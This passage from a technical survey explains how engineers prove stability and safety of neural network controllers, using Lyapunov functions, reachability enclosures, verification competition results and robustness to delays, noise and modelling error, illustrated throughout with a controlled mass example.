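An optimisation program then searches for the worst state. With 20 undecided neurons there are about a million on–off patterns, although good solvers rule out most of them without trying them. The usual version needs a plant made of linear pieces, so a curved plant must be approximated. *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (2026) extends the method to quadratic Lyapunov functions and uses network structures that make V positive by design. It leaves higher-dimensional systems to future work.

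In 2021, Yin, Seiler and Arcak published a method for neural network controllers that replaces each neuron with a quadratic inequality the neuron satisfies. For example, if the input z is between −1 and 1, the activation function tanh(z) lies between 0.76z and z. The method then solves a semidefinite program, an optimisation problem whose unknowns are matrices, to search for a single Lyapunov function V that decreases along the system's trajectories for every function these inequalities allow.

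For the mass, this can be done by hand. The V that works for A also works for any velocity gain from 0.21 to 20. For a given state, V' changes linearly with the gain, so if it is negative at both ends of this range, it is negative in between. The gain can vary from state to state, so any network of the form û = −x − (damping force) is stable if its damping force always lies between 0.21v and 20v.

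The method needs no splitting, but its proof must also cover many functions that the network doesn't compute, so it can fail to prove that a stable loop is stable. The program grows with the number of neurons, and Li and colleagues say such methods typically scale poorly, partly because they make little use of graphics processors.

**Stability by construction.** An engineer could use the last result as a design rule by having a network compute the velocity gain from the state, then passing its output through a function that keeps it between 0.5 and 3. Every such network stabilises the mass, even one with random weights, so no check is needed after training. However, this design restricts the controller by fixing the spring term. It also required finding a V that suited the whole family of controllers, which can be as hard for a complicated nonlinear plant as verifying one network. The fixed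 slopes in the 2022 design by Nakamura-Zimmerer and colleagues are a more limited version, which guarantees stability only near the target.

**Taylor bounds.** If a function is smooth, a limit on its curvature gives a bound over a whole region. For a function Φ with curvature of at most H and a box with centre c,

Φ(x) ≥ Φ(c) + ∇Φ(c)·(x − c) − ½H·|x − c|²

*Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) uses bounds of this type, splits boxes in the same way, and trains networks whose structure limits H. The last term shrinks by a factor of four each time the box halves in width, so smooth networks need fewer splits.

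*Hyperlyve* (Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues, 2026) proves that the verification problem is co-NP-complete when V is a ReLU network. A violation is therefore easy to confirm once someone has found it, but every known method for proving that there are none can take exponentially long in the worst case.

### Training the controller and the certificate together

If the network is already trained, the engineer can only look for a Lyapunov function V that fits it, and there may be no V simple enough to verify. Many researchers therefore train V and the controller together. The usual method is counterexample-guided synthesis, which alternates between searching for states that violate the Lyapunov conditions and adjusting the weights to remove the violations. The search concentrates on the worst states it can find, instead of averaging a Lyapunov penalty over a fixed set of states.

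In each round, Yang and colleagues start from random states in the box and move each one by gradient steps towards a larger violation. They add the resulting states to the training data and update the controller and V together. The loss also encourages a certified region that includes chosen starting states, and penalises large weights because steep networks are harder to verify. If the controller can't measure the full state, a third network estimates it, and the loss includes that network's errors. The box starts small and grows during training.

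This search uses only gradients, so it takes little compute but can miss violations. Earlier methods called an SMT or mixed-integer solver in every round to avoid missing any. Yang and colleagues found the gradient search good enough for training, and leave the rigorous check until the end. It also mattered that they required a decrease in V only inside the certified region. When they required it in the whole box for a simulated quadrotor, the search kept finding counterexamples and the controller never became verifiable.

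Training can also directly raise the verifier's lower bound on F, an approach called certified training. Gradient methods can do this because the bound depends smoothly enough on the weights. *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control* (2024) combines this approach with splitting boxes during training. Li and colleagues report that, on a planar quadrotor, a model from certified training took a fifth as long to verify as one trained on counterexamples.

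None of these losses rewards performance beyond the required decay rate. Yang and colleagues train mainly for a large certified region, so a controller could achieve one and still overshoot badly or waste control effort. An engineer who wants to keep the reference controller's behaviour has to add a loss term for it, which may make the conditions harder to satisfy.

### What the methods can handle

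The largest problem that Yang and colleagues verified was a quadrotor moving in a vertical plane, with its state estimated from six laser scanner distance readings rather than measured directly. The proof covers eight variables, which describe the true state and the error in the estimate. They also verified a pendulum whose motor could supply only a third of the torque needed to hold it horizontal. Earlier work had allowed about eight times the torque needed to hold it there, which makes the task much easier.

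Yarbrough and colleagues take the controller as given and train only V. Their V is a ReLU network, so it is piecewise linear, and their program Hyperlyve lists all the pieces. V is positive everywhere on a piece if it is positive at the corners. Its gradient is constant on each piece, so only the motion of the plant and controller still has to be bounded. The program also returns a counterexample from every piece that fails, which provides more data for the next round of training. In an early round for one system with three state variables, it found 221 counterexamples in 12 seconds.

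| Study | System | State variables in the proof | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | pendulum, full state measured | 2 | 33 s |
| Yang and colleagues | pendulum, only angle measured | 4 | 94 s |
| Yang and colleagues | planar quadrotor, full state measured | 6 | 1.1 hours |
| Yang and colleagues | planar quadrotor with laser scanner | 8 | 8.9 hours |
| Yarbrough and colleagues | pendulum, controller with 2 layers of 6 neurons | 2 | 11 s |
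| Yarbrough and colleagues | two-joint robot arm, controller with 4 layers of 64 neurons | 4 | 53 minutes |
| Yarbrough and colleagues | epidemic model without a neural controller | 10 | 77 s |

The times for Yarbrough and colleagues include training V, while those for Yang and colleagues cover only the final verification. For the robot arm, the final check took 143 seconds. α,β-CROWN did not reach an answer within an hour when given the same arm and V as a single problem, even with a graphics processor.

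The ten-variable result is less relevant here because the epidemic model's only network is V. The arm is the largest loop in that study with a neural controller. Its controller has about 13,000 adjustable numbers, while the virtual sensor in the turbulent channel had 277,473 adjustable numbers and more than 130,000 inputs.

Only a sublevel set of V inside the box is a proven region of attraction. Yarbrough and colleagues count the whole box as certified, which they say typically gives a much larger volume than a region of attraction, but a motion can leave the box even while V is falling. The arm's box, for example, allows each joint to turn up to 22.5° either way. A joint that starts at that limit and is still moving outwards leaves the box at once, and the proof doesn't apply outside it.

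Tools also differ in how large a region around the target they leave out of the proof. Yarbrough and colleagues exclude states within 0.000001 of the target, and report distances of about 0.0001 and 0.01 for two tools based on dReal. An earlier method built on α,β-CROWN excludes states within about 0.1, though on a rescaled measure.

### An annual competition

Since 2020, researchers have compared verification programs in a yearly competition, VNN-COMP. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on 13 programs. α,β-CROWN came first, and Vibecheck, a new program written largely by AI, came a close second.

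One of the benchmarks, LSNC-ReLU, concerns Lyapunov stability. For each of its 80 problems, a tool must prove that the conditions hold in a ring c₁ < V < c₂ around the target of a planar quadrotor, or find a counterexample. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck solved all 80, with 68 proofs and 12 counterexamples. Two other tools found some of the counterexamples, but no other tool proved any of the cases. The team behind α,β-CROWN proposed this benchmark and trained its controllers with certified training, which makes networks easier to verify with the kind of bounds α,β-CROWN computes. Vibecheck's equal score shows that α,β-CROWN isn't the only tool that can solve these problems, but controllers trained without verification in mind may be much harder to verify.

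The quadrotor model in this benchmark is itself a small ReLU network, trained to approximate the real equations of motion. A proof about that network applies to the equations only if someone also bounds the difference between them.

A second benchmark, cersyve, covers control tasks with two to six state variables. In each of its 12 problems, a tool must determine whether a loop that starts in a safe set stays there, which is a weaker property than returning to a target. Three tools solved all 12, and two more solved 11.

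The competition also shows that verification programs make mistakes. Eight of the 13 programs gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as wrong or that lacked a valid counterexample. α,β-CROWN had one such answer, on a benchmark designed to hide counterexamples, and another had 955. Outside the competition, Yang and colleagues found that an earlier program had skipped parts of the box when it verified an aircraft model with six state variables. The corrected version could not complete the proof.

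Rounding is one reason a proof can be wrong. The theory assumes exact numbers, but verifiers and controllers both compute with a limited number of digits, so a margin close to zero can change sign. As a longer-term goal, Ladner and colleagues want tools to output each proof in a form that a separate program can check. An engineer would then need to trust only the checker, which can be much simpler than the verifier.

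## How are limits on overshoot and other transients proved?

A Lyapunov function gives only a loose limit on overshoot. Because V can't rise, the mass stays in the sublevel set where it started. The quadratic functions in the previous section take the same value 1 m short of the target as 1 m past it, so after a 1 m step that set always includes a position of 2 m. W gives a limit of 2.15 m for the reference controller, whose true peak is 1.046 m. A's certificate gives 2.02 m, although A peaks at 1.53 m. These limits are too loose to check an overshoot requirement, and the controller with the lower limit has the higher peak. To prove that the position stays below 1.1 m, engineers usually compute which states the loop can reach at each moment from a given set of starting states.

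### Requirements as sets and times

Akinwande, Katz and colleagues (2026), in *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems*, write such requirements with a set of starting states, a goal set and a set of states to avoid. Let R(t) be the reachable set, meaning all the states the loop can occupy at time t. For a mass that starts near 0 m with its target at 1 m, an engineer might require:

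- **Never exceed:** from 0 to 10 seconds, R(t) contains no state with x ≥ 1.1.
- **Reach:** from every start, the position enters the band from 0.99 to 1.01 m within 7 seconds.
- **Stay:** from 7 to 10 seconds, all of R(t) lies inside that band.

The reference controller meets all three conditions. B peaks at 1.067 m, within the limit, but settles at 1.02 m, outside the band. A exceeds the limit and is still oscillating at 7 seconds, yet it meets the "reach" condition because it passes through the band as it overshoots the target. A deadline for reaching the band is therefore of little use without a condition on what happens afterwards.

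### One control period at a time

A digital controller reads the state, computes a command and holds it until the next reading. *Open- and Closed-Loop Neural Network Verification using Polynomial Zonotopes* (2022) describes a reachability calculation that follows the same cycle:

1. Enclose all the commands the network can give for states in the current set. The bound propagation described earlier can do this.
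2. Enclose every motion of the plant over one control period, for every such command. The enclosure has to cover the whole period, since the position could pass its limit between two readings.
3. Take the set at the end of the period as the new current set, and repeat.

An enclosure may be larger than necessary, but it never leaves out a true motion. If all the enclosures stay below 1.1 m, so does every true motion. If one extends past 1.1 m, the loop may break the limit, or the enclosure may just be too large.

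The calculation can also run backwards, starting from the unsafe states and finding every state that could lead to them. The loop is safe if none of these is a starting state. Akinwande and colleagues note that this is harder because it requires propagating sets backwards through the network. They combine both directions in one algorithm.

### Why enclosures grow

The simplest enclosure is a box, with an interval for each state variable. Suppose the mass starts within 0.01 m of zero, with a speed of at most 0.01 m/s in either direction, and the controller updates its command every 0.1 seconds. While it holds the command u, Newton's law gives exactly

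x_next = x + 0.1v + 0.005u

v_next = v + 0.1u

The reference command is u = 1 − x − 1.4v, which lies between 0.976 and 1.024 for this box. The next velocity then lies between −0.01 + 0.0976 = 0.0876 and 0.01 + 0.1024 = 0.1124. Its interval has grown from ±0.01 to ±0.0124, although the controller damps the motion. The upper end combines the highest velocity with the largest command, which the controller gives only at the lowest velocity.

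Substituting the command into the equations first avoids this mistake:

x_next = 0.005 + 0.995x + 0.093v

v_next = 0.1 − 0.1x + 0.86v

The velocity interval now shrinks to ±0.0096. For a neural network, the linear bounds from bound propagation serve the same purpose, since they express the command in terms of the state, plus or minus an error.

| Time | Box, command treated as independent | Box after substitution | True range |
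|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s | ±0.0111 m, ±0.0124 m/s | ±0.0109 m, ±0.0096 m/s | ±0.0109 m, ±0.0096 m/s |
| 0.2 s | ±0.0125 m, ±0.0152 m/s | ±0.0117 m, ±0.0093 m/s | ±0.0115 m, ±0.0092 m/s |
| 4.2 s (the peak) | ±12 m | ±0.076 m | ±0.0005 m |

Even after substitution, the box ends up 150 times too wide. After one period, the true set is a slanted parallelogram, and the box around it includes corners that the loop can't reach. The next step treats those corners as real states and encloses their successors too, which is known as the wrapping effect. The survey *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026) says this effect makes error build up rapidly when engineers simply chain enclosures of the network and the plant together.

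The upper end of the substituted box passes 1.1 m at 3.8 seconds, so the proof fails even though the loop never exceeds 1.047 m. If the engineer halves both sides of the starting box and follows the four pieces separately, the upper bound on position at the peak is 1.084 m. But the enclosures keep growing and pass 1.1 m after about 6 seconds. Each further halving delays this by another 1.6 seconds and multiplies the number of boxes by four.

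Splitting the starting set can still be worthwhile. *Efficient Reachability Analysis of Closed-Loop Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (Everett, Habibi and How, 2021) uses bounds that are looser than earlier ones based on semidefinite programs but take much less time to compute. Using some of the saved time to split the starting set made the final bounds tighter than the earlier ones.

### Better shapes

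A zonotope is a centre plus a sum of fixed vectors, called generators, each multiplied by a coefficient between −1 and 1. In two dimensions it is a polygon with parallel opposite sides. A linear step maps each generator exactly, so a zonotope can slant with the true set without wrapping. For the mass under the reference controller, it gives the true range of ±0.0005 m at the peak, which proves the limit without splitting. With a nonlinear network, each period adds new generators to cover the approximation error. Software has to merge some of them to keep the number manageable, which loses some precision. Polynomial zonotopes also allow products of the coefficients, so they can have curved edges.

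A Taylor model writes the state at a given time as a polynomial in the starting state, plus an interval that covers the error. The polynomial is accurate around one point, and the error interval can become very large when the set of states is wide. *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) replaces the Taylor polynomial with one fitted to the whole range. The paper compares the methods on six test cases, each of which was safe in 50,000 simulated runs. Intervals proved safety in none of the six, Taylor polynomials in three, and the new polynomials in five. In two cases, the Taylor method's bounds on the state diverged around step 20 of 100.

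The starting set was modestly wider, by 5% for a cruise-control network and by 25% to 67% for networks controlling a cart with a rotating weight.

Reachable sets can be computed exactly for some loops. *Safety Verification of Neural Feedback Systems Based on Constrained Zonotopes* (2022) gives an algorithm that doesn't approximate the network, but the number of sets it has to track grows exponentially.

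### Proofs without a time limit

A reachability calculation that covers 10 seconds proves nothing about the eleventh. A barrier function can remove the time limit. It is a function h of the state that is positive or zero in a safe set and negative outside it. Li and colleagues give the condition

h' ≥ −αh wherever h ≥ 0

for some α > 0. The closer the loop comes to the edge of the safe set, the more slowly h may fall, so h never becomes negative.

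The earlier proof that the mass can't leave the disc x² + v² < 1 under network D works this way. In that proof, h = 1 − x² − v² never decreases while the state is inside the disc, so the condition holds for any α.

This h can't prove the overshoot limit because, like the Lyapunov functions, it is symmetric about the target. A barrier function that could prove it would have to allow a start 1 m below the target but not a position 0.1 m above it. Finding such a function is often as hard as finding a Lyapunov function. It would also cover only "never exceed" requirements, since a barrier function doesn't show that the loop reaches the target.

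For the mass, it is easier to combine two methods, using boxes up to the peak and W after it. The first method splits the starting box into 16 pieces and follows the substituted boxes to 4.2 seconds, the time of the peak. The position stays below 1.07 m in all of them, and W is below 0.008 in all of them at 4.2 seconds. W would have to reach 0.0106 for the mass to be at 1.1 m, which is 0.1 m past the target. Since W also falls from one control period to the next, the position stays below 1.1 m after that.

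### What four tools could prove in 2026

Since 2019, researchers have compared reachability tools for neural network controllers in a yearly friendly competition, ARCH-COMP. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest edition, in which four tools ran on the same hardware. CORA encloses both network and plant with polynomial zonotopes. CROWN-Reach combines the bounds behind α,β-CROWN with Taylor models of the plant. JuliaReach uses zonotopes for the network and Taylor models for the plant. immrax uses intervals and polytopes, and assumes that the network updates its command continuously.

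One of the 12 benchmarks is an adaptive cruise control. A network with five layers of 20 neurons each receives the set speed, the desired time gap, the car's own speed, and the distance and relative speed of the car ahead. Every 0.1 seconds it chooses an acceleration. The cars start 79 to 100 m apart, with the controlled car at about 30 m/s and the lead car at about 32 m/s. The lead car then brakes at about 2 m/s². For the next 5 seconds, the distance has to satisfy

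distance ≥ 10 + 1.4 · (own speed)

which is about 52 m at the start. All four tools proved this, in times from 0.12 to 3.2 seconds. The proof covers every combination of starting positions and speeds in the stated ranges, but it ends while the lead car is still braking.

| Benchmark | CORA | CROWN-Reach | immrax | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | proved, 3.2 s | proved, 2.9 s | proved, 0.12 s | proved, 0.49 s |
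| Cart with rotating weight, stay in a box for 20 s | proved, 9.0 s | proved, 2.9 s | – | proved, 66 s |
| Same cart, reach a goal (two networks) | proved, 2.4 and 4.7 s | proved, 5.9 and 7.1 s | proved, 0.04 s each | proved, 0.12 and 0.15 s |
| Unicycle-type car, reach a goal | proved, 8.0 s | proved, 11 s | – | proved, 7.1 s |
| Aircraft collision advisories (8 cases) | 3 proved, 5 refuted | 3 proved, 5 refuted | – | 2 proved, 2 refuted |
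| Single pendulum | proved, 4.1 s | proved, 0.65 s | refuted, 0.03 s | proved, 4.1 s |
| Double pendulum, "less robust" network | open | proved, 67 s | – | proved, 14 min |
| Double pendulum, "more robust" network | refuted, 5.6 s | refuted, 1.2 s | – | refuted, 0.39 s |
| Airplane | refuted, 6.8 s | refuted, 6.1 s | – | refuted, 1.9 s |
| Attitude of a rigid body | proved, 5.2 s | proved, 3.2 s | unclear | proved, 7.2 s |
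| Quadrotor | proved, 33 s | proved, 58 min | – | open |
| Robot avoiding an obstacle, standard network | proved, 412 s | proved, 135 s | – | open |
| Same robot, network trained for robustness | proved, 2.3 s | proved, 22 s | proved, 33 s | proved, 7.6 s |
| Cart and pole | smaller starting set, 227 s | open | – | – |
| Spacecraft docking | open | – | – | open |

A dash means the tool has no listed result. The "more robust" double-pendulum network faced a stricter requirement than the other, so its failure doesn't mean it is the worse controller. immrax's result for the rigid body is unclear because Sasaki and colleagues list it as refuted in their table but verified in their text.

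Three benchmarks set requirements on transients much like those for the mass. The pendulum's angle starts between 1 and 1.175 radians and must be between 0 and 1 radian from 0.5 to 1 second. The quadrotor must climb from an altitude within 0.4 m of zero to between 0.94 and 1.06 m and remain there, over a 5-second horizon. The cart and pole must settle so that the position, angle and angular velocity are all within 0.001 of zero from 8 to 10 seconds.

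The pendulum also shows that a verdict can depend on how often the controller updates its command. The three tools that model a command held for 0.05 seconds proved the requirement. With continuous updates, immrax found a starting state from which the pendulum enters the permitted range too late. Both verdicts can be right because the loops are different. On the track, holding the command for 0.1 seconds leaves the reference controller's peak at 1.046 m but raises A's from 1.53 to 1.57 m.

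In the collision-advisory cases, the result depends on which of the permitted accelerations the pilot chooses. When the pilot's aircraft starts out descending at 22.5 feet per second, CORA and CROWN-Reach proved that it avoids the other aircraft if the pilot always picks the middle of the permitted accelerations. They also proved that it does not always avoid the other aircraft if the pilot makes the worst permitted choice.

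### Compared with 2025 and 2024

The 12 benchmarks have stayed the same since 2024. Five tools took part in both 2024 and 2025. One of them, NNV, which represents sets as "stars", did not take part in 2026. *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) describes the 2025 results as comparable with those of 2024. Sasaki and colleagues describe the returning tools' 2026 verdicts as essentially unchanged from 2025.

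Most of the recent progress has been in speed. JuliaReach took 25 minutes on the double pendulum in 2024 and 40 minutes in 2025. It took 14 minutes in 2026, after its developers rewrote libraries that had been slowed by changes to the Julia compiler. CORA's time for the quadrotor fell from 215 seconds in 2024 to 33 seconds in 2026. CORA had not proved the obstacle benchmark for the standard network in 2024, but has since done so by repeatedly splitting the starting set.

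The 2024 edition included GoTube, a statistical tool that seemed to do better than any tool in 2026. *ARCH-COMP24 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2024) lists a GoTube verdict on every benchmark, including the full cart-and-pole problem in 40 seconds, though for spacecraft docking it needed a starting set with half the radius. GoTube ran at a confidence level of 90%, so its "verified" is a weaker claim than a proof. It copes with long runs because it doesn't accumulate enclosure errors from step to step.

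The longer record is more encouraging. In 2019 there were five benchmarks, and the three tools verified fewer than two each on average.

### How far the method reaches

The networks in the competition are small, with at most a thousand neurons and five hidden layers. The largest takes 12 inputs, far fewer than the virtual sensor in the turbulent channel. Tools can bound far larger networks in isolation, but in a loop the enclosure from each step becomes the input to the next, so the errors build up.

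The number of control periods matters more than the number of seconds. In its test, the cart with the rotating weight runs for 20 seconds with one command per second, or 20 periods. The cart and pole run for 10 seconds with a command every 0.02 seconds, or 500 periods. CORA could prove the cart-and-pole requirement only after shrinking the starting range of each of the four state variables to 40% of its width, leaving 2.6% of the original volume.

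The width of the starting set also explains the quadrotor results. The quadrotor has 12 state variables, six of which start anywhere within 0.4 of zero. CROWN-Reach divided this set into 1,024 pieces and took almost an hour. JuliaReach succeeded only with a range a hundred times narrower in each of the six variables. A proof for a range this narrow covers little more than a single simulated run. An engineer needs a proof that covers every state in which the controller might take over.

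How a network was trained can matter as much as the tool. The two networks in the obstacle benchmark have the same size and task. Developers trained the first by ordinary reinforcement learning and the second on whole sets of states, so that small changes in the state would have little effect. CORA took 412 seconds on the first network and 2.3 seconds on the second.

An "open" result does not mean that the controller failed. Xie and Alanwar point out that "unknown" carries no information, because it occurs both for unsafe loops and for safe loops with loose enclosures. Spacecraft docking is probably a safe loop with loose enclosures, since simulations suggest that the controller respects its speed limit, but no tool has proved this for the full starting set.

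Refuting a requirement is much easier than proving it, because one bad run is enough. For the airplane, JuliaReach started from the highest value of every variable, and the plane left its permitted range within seven control periods. CORA and JuliaReach also enclose the bad run rigorously, to rule out rounding errors in the simulation as the cause. For network A, a single run from rest would refute the requirement. If a search for a bad run finds nothing and the proof still fails, the engineer can split the starting set further, try a tool with tighter enclosures, or retrain the network to make it easier to verify.

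## How far do proofs and simulations hold for the real machine?

A verifier works only on the equations the engineer gives it. The proofs for the mass assumed that it weighs exactly 1 kg, that the force acts without delay and that the sensors have no error. No real machine meets these assumptions exactly, so the engineer has to find out how much deviation from them the loop tolerates, include that deviation in the proof, and test the machine itself.

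### What the model leaves out

Sensors, computers and motors all take time. With a delay τ, the loop of the mass obeys the equation given earlier, λ² + (gλ + 1)·exp(−λτ) = 0. At the longest delay it tolerates, some oscillation neither grows nor decays, so λ = iω. Comparing sizes and angles then gives

ω⁴ = 1 + g²ω² and τ = arctan(gω)/ω

For the reference controller, ω is 1.54 rad/s and the delay limit τ is 0.74 seconds. For A, ω is 1.04 rad/s and τ is 0.38 seconds. B has the reference gains, so it has the same limit. C is unstable even without a delay. The Lyapunov functions for the reference controller and A are valid proofs, but they contain no information about these limits.

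Sampling has a similar effect, because a command held for a period T is on average T/2 old. The loop is stable only if T is below both 2g and 2/g, which limits T to less than 1.43 seconds for the reference controller and 0.80 seconds for A.

Checking one change at a time can miss instability caused by changes in combination. The reference loop is stable with a mass of 0.5 kg and no delay, and with a mass of 1 kg and a delay of 0.5 seconds. With a mass of 0.5 kg and a delay of 0.5 seconds it is unstable, because halving the mass doubles the loop's gain and lowers the longest tolerable delay to 0.46 seconds. *An Introduction to Disk Margins* (Seiler, Packard and Gahinet, 2020) warns that optimising the gain and phase margins can make a loop less tolerant of simultaneous changes. It recommends disk margins, which measure how much gain and phase can vary together.

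Flexing can reverse the ranking of two controllers. Suppose the mass is actually two 0.5 kg halves joined by a stiff spring, with the motor on one half and the sensor on the other. The halves vibrate against each other at 50 rad/s with a damping ratio of 0.01. Without control, this vibration dies out as exp(−0.5t). But because the halves move in opposite directions, a force that opposes the velocity at the sensor pushes the motor's half the way it is already going. This adds about g/2 to the growth rate, which becomes −0.5 + 0.7 = 0.2 for the reference controller, making its loop unstable, and −0.5 + 0.2 = −0.3 for A, whose loop is stable.

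| | Reference | A |
|---|---|---|
| Longest delay, 1 kg | 0.74 s | 0.38 s |
| Longest delay, 0.5 kg | 0.46 s | 0.36 s |
| Longest hold between updates | 1.43 s | 0.80 s |
| Two halves joined by a spring | vibration doubles about every 3.5 s | stable |

Motors can also deliver only limited force. Without a force limit, the reference controller overshoots by 4.6%. With a limit of 1 N, it overshoots by 12% after a 10 m step and by 64% after a 100 m step, because it starts braking too late. The mass still settles eventually, but an unstable plant may not. If a pendulum leans so far that its motor can't lift it, no controller can keep it from falling.

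Sensor noise affects the command through the velocity estimate. If position readings are accurate to 1 mm and the controller computes velocity from two readings taken 0.1 seconds apart, the velocity can be wrong by up to 0.02 m/s and the command by up to 0.029 N. Ignoring the small delay this calculation adds, the earlier bound of 1.1δ limits the resulting offset to 3.2 cm. Taking readings twice as often would shorten the delay but double the possible velocity error.

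Rounding on the controller's chip adds another error. If the chip rounds each command to the nearest 0.01 N, the error is at most 0.005 N and the offset at most 5.5 mm. Rounding inside the network is harder to bound. Because of this internal rounding, Ladner and colleagues ran every counterexample reported in the 2026 verification competition in one fixed software environment. A counterexample that worked only within a tolerance of 0.0001 still earned points, but it did not count as evidence against another tool's proof. They note that such borderline cases may give different results in other software.

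### Cameras and laser scanners

The errors of a camera or laser scanner depend on the whole scene, whereas a delay is a single number. *Case Study* (2019) describes verified neural network controllers that steer a model racing car using LiDAR, a laser scanner that measures distances. On the real car, with every reflective surface covered, about 90% of the runs were safe. LiDAR faults caused the crashes in the other runs, and there were more crashes when the surfaces were uncovered. The researchers could reproduce the fault patterns in simulation, but they couldn't train a controller that handled them.

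The proofs may have been correct, but the real sensor did not behave like the modelled one. A laser beam that bounces off a metal surface returns a false distance, which looks like a gap in the wall. *Data-Driven Modeling and Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems* (2023) uses a classifier to model such faults in scans of 21 distances, so that a proof can include them. The proof then depends on how well the classifier represents the real scanner's faults.

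### Putting the uncertainty into the proof

If an engineer knows only a range for some parameter, the proof can treat it as an extra variable and require V to fall for every value in the range. Let b be the acceleration that one newton of command produces, so b = 1 in the original model. For the reference controller and the earlier function W,

W' = −b·x² + 2.83(1 − b)·xv − (2b − 1)·v²

For any realistic b above 2/3, this is negative everywhere except at the target. W therefore proves stability for masses up to 1.5 kg. The proof also holds if b changes over time, for example as the motor heats up and weakens.

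The loop is stable for every constant mass m, because the function ½x² + ½mv² falls at the rate 1.4v². But this function contains the mass, so the proof fails if the mass can change during the run. A single function that works for the whole range of masses would also cover a changing mass, but it is harder to find.

A disturbance such as wind may never let the mass settle, so the aim becomes a region that the loop cannot leave. For loops that act in time steps, Li and colleagues use the condition

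V_next ≤ (1 − κ)V + ψ(w)

where w is the disturbance and ψ(w) never exceeds a limit ν. If ν is at most κρ and V starts at or below ρ, then V_next is at most (1 − κ)ρ + κρ = ρ, so V never rises above ρ. The verifier has to check every combination of state and disturbance, so each disturbance adds a dimension to the box. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* describes both training and verification as much more demanding for this reason.

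For the mass under a load d, the function V = x² + gxv + v² satisfies

V' ≤ −gV + 2|d|√V

V therefore falls whenever √V exceeds 2|d|/g. This guarantees that a mass starting at the target stays within 2.0 m of it per newton of load under the reference controller, and within 5.1 m under A. The true worst cases are 1.1 m and 3.2 m per newton, so these bounds are loose, but they still show A's weak damping.

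Some modelling errors can't be expressed as a range of parameter values. *Stability Margins of Neural Network Controllers* (2024) extends disk margins to neural controllers by requiring stability for every plant whose unmodelled part has a gain below α. Such a margin can cover small neglected dynamics, but not the flexing in the example, because at its resonance the two-part mass responds about 50 times as strongly as the rigid one.

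### Smaller guaranteed regions

Making a proof cover more possible plants can shrink the region it guarantees. *Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training* (Junnarkar, Sonmez and Arcak, 2026) studies a simulated pendulum whose motor can only just hold it horizontal. In one case, a disturbance of up to 10% of the maximum torque acts on the pendulum. In another, the torque differs from the command by up to 25%, and this difference can change from moment to moment. Both cases start from the same small recurrent controller.

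| Method | Certified area, disturbance | Certified area, torque error |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix inequalities | 0.16 | 0.80 |
| α,β-CROWN, before training | 8.2 | 6.0 |
| After training the certificate | 10.8 | 7.1 |
| After training certificate and controller | 12.5 | 8.1 |

The areas are in radians times radians per second. For the disturbance, a different proof method enlarged the certified region 51-fold with the same controller. A small certified region may therefore be due more to a weak proof than to a weak controller.

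The torque column certifies stability, while the disturbance column certifies a limit on how strongly the pendulum responds, so the difference between them doesn't measure the effect of uncertainty. The limit is loose, because at the largest disturbance it would allow a root-mean-square state of 7.5, in radians and radians per second combined. The guarantee that the pendulum never leaves the certified region is probably more useful.

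Serry, Fitzsimmons and Liu (2026), in *Safe and Robust Domains of Attraction for Discrete-Time Systems*, compared the regions certified for the same plants when uncertainty is ignored and when it is included. They used neural networks as certificates, not controllers, and trained one on the nominal model, which fixes each uncertain quantity at the middle of its range, and another on the full range.

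The nominal networks gave the largest certified regions when the uncertainty was ignored, but gave none in two of the three examples when it was included. Those two were a power system with uncertain damping and a rod whose pivot position could be off by up to 4% of its length in either direction. With the uncertainty included, the networks trained on the full range gave the largest regions in all three examples. Preparing their training data took roughly 150 to 760 times as long, because each starting state needed 1,000 or more random trajectories instead of one.

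Even without uncertainty, a certified region can be smaller than the true one. For the magnetically levitated ball in *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data*, the Lyapunov function also decreases at many states outside the certified region.

### Learning the plant and its error

The ranges have to come from somewhere, and one source is data. Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees*, provided an early method. They start with a rough physical model and learn its errors with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives a prediction μ of the next state and an uncertainty σ. They assume that, with high probability, the true next state is within βσ of μ for all states and commands at once. If V changes by at most L per unit of distance, it is enough to check that

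V(μ) + Lβσ < V(x) − m

at each point of a grid, where the margin m covers the states in between. New data reduce σ, so more states pass and the certified region grows. The method collects data only where it can show that the plant will stay inside the region already certified.

For the mass, a similar check with W would fail if the estimate were b = 1 ± 0.4, because that range includes values below 2/3. If more data narrowed the estimate to 1 ± 0.3, the proof would succeed.

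Berkenkamp and colleagues tested their method on a simulated pendulum, starting from a model with too little mass and no friction. After 50 data points, the certified region had grown, and the pendulum never fell during learning. But the theoretical β was so conservative that they replaced it with 2. With that value, the bound holds with high probability for each state separately, not for all states together, so the tested guarantee is weaker than the theorem's.

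*Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration and Reinforcement Learning* (Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues, 2019) extended the approach to whole predicted trajectories. Its planner must end each plan in a safe set, which guarantees that a safe command remains available at every step.

The plant model can also be a neural network, as in the verification competition's quadrotor benchmark. The engineer then needs a bound on that network's error. An error in the model's acceleration acts like a load, and if the acceleration is wrong by at most ε, the reference controller keeps the mass within 2.0ε of its target. The model's validation error doesn't provide this ε, for the same reason a controller's validation error didn't provide δ. A model can even have the wrong sign, as the metal caster's logs showed. A correct proof about such a model could certify a controller that pushes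 the real mass away from its target.

### What test runs add

Runs on the real machine include the flexing, delays and sensor faults that a model leaves out. Before risking the machine, engineers often do hardware-in-the-loop tests, which connect the real control computer to a simulator that calculates the machine's response in real time. These tests can reveal late commands, rounding errors and software faults, but not flexing that the simulator leaves out.

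A series of successful runs gives a limit on the failure rate. If each run fails with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of no failure in N runs is (1 − p)ᴺ. Setting this to 5% gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/N) ≈ 3/N

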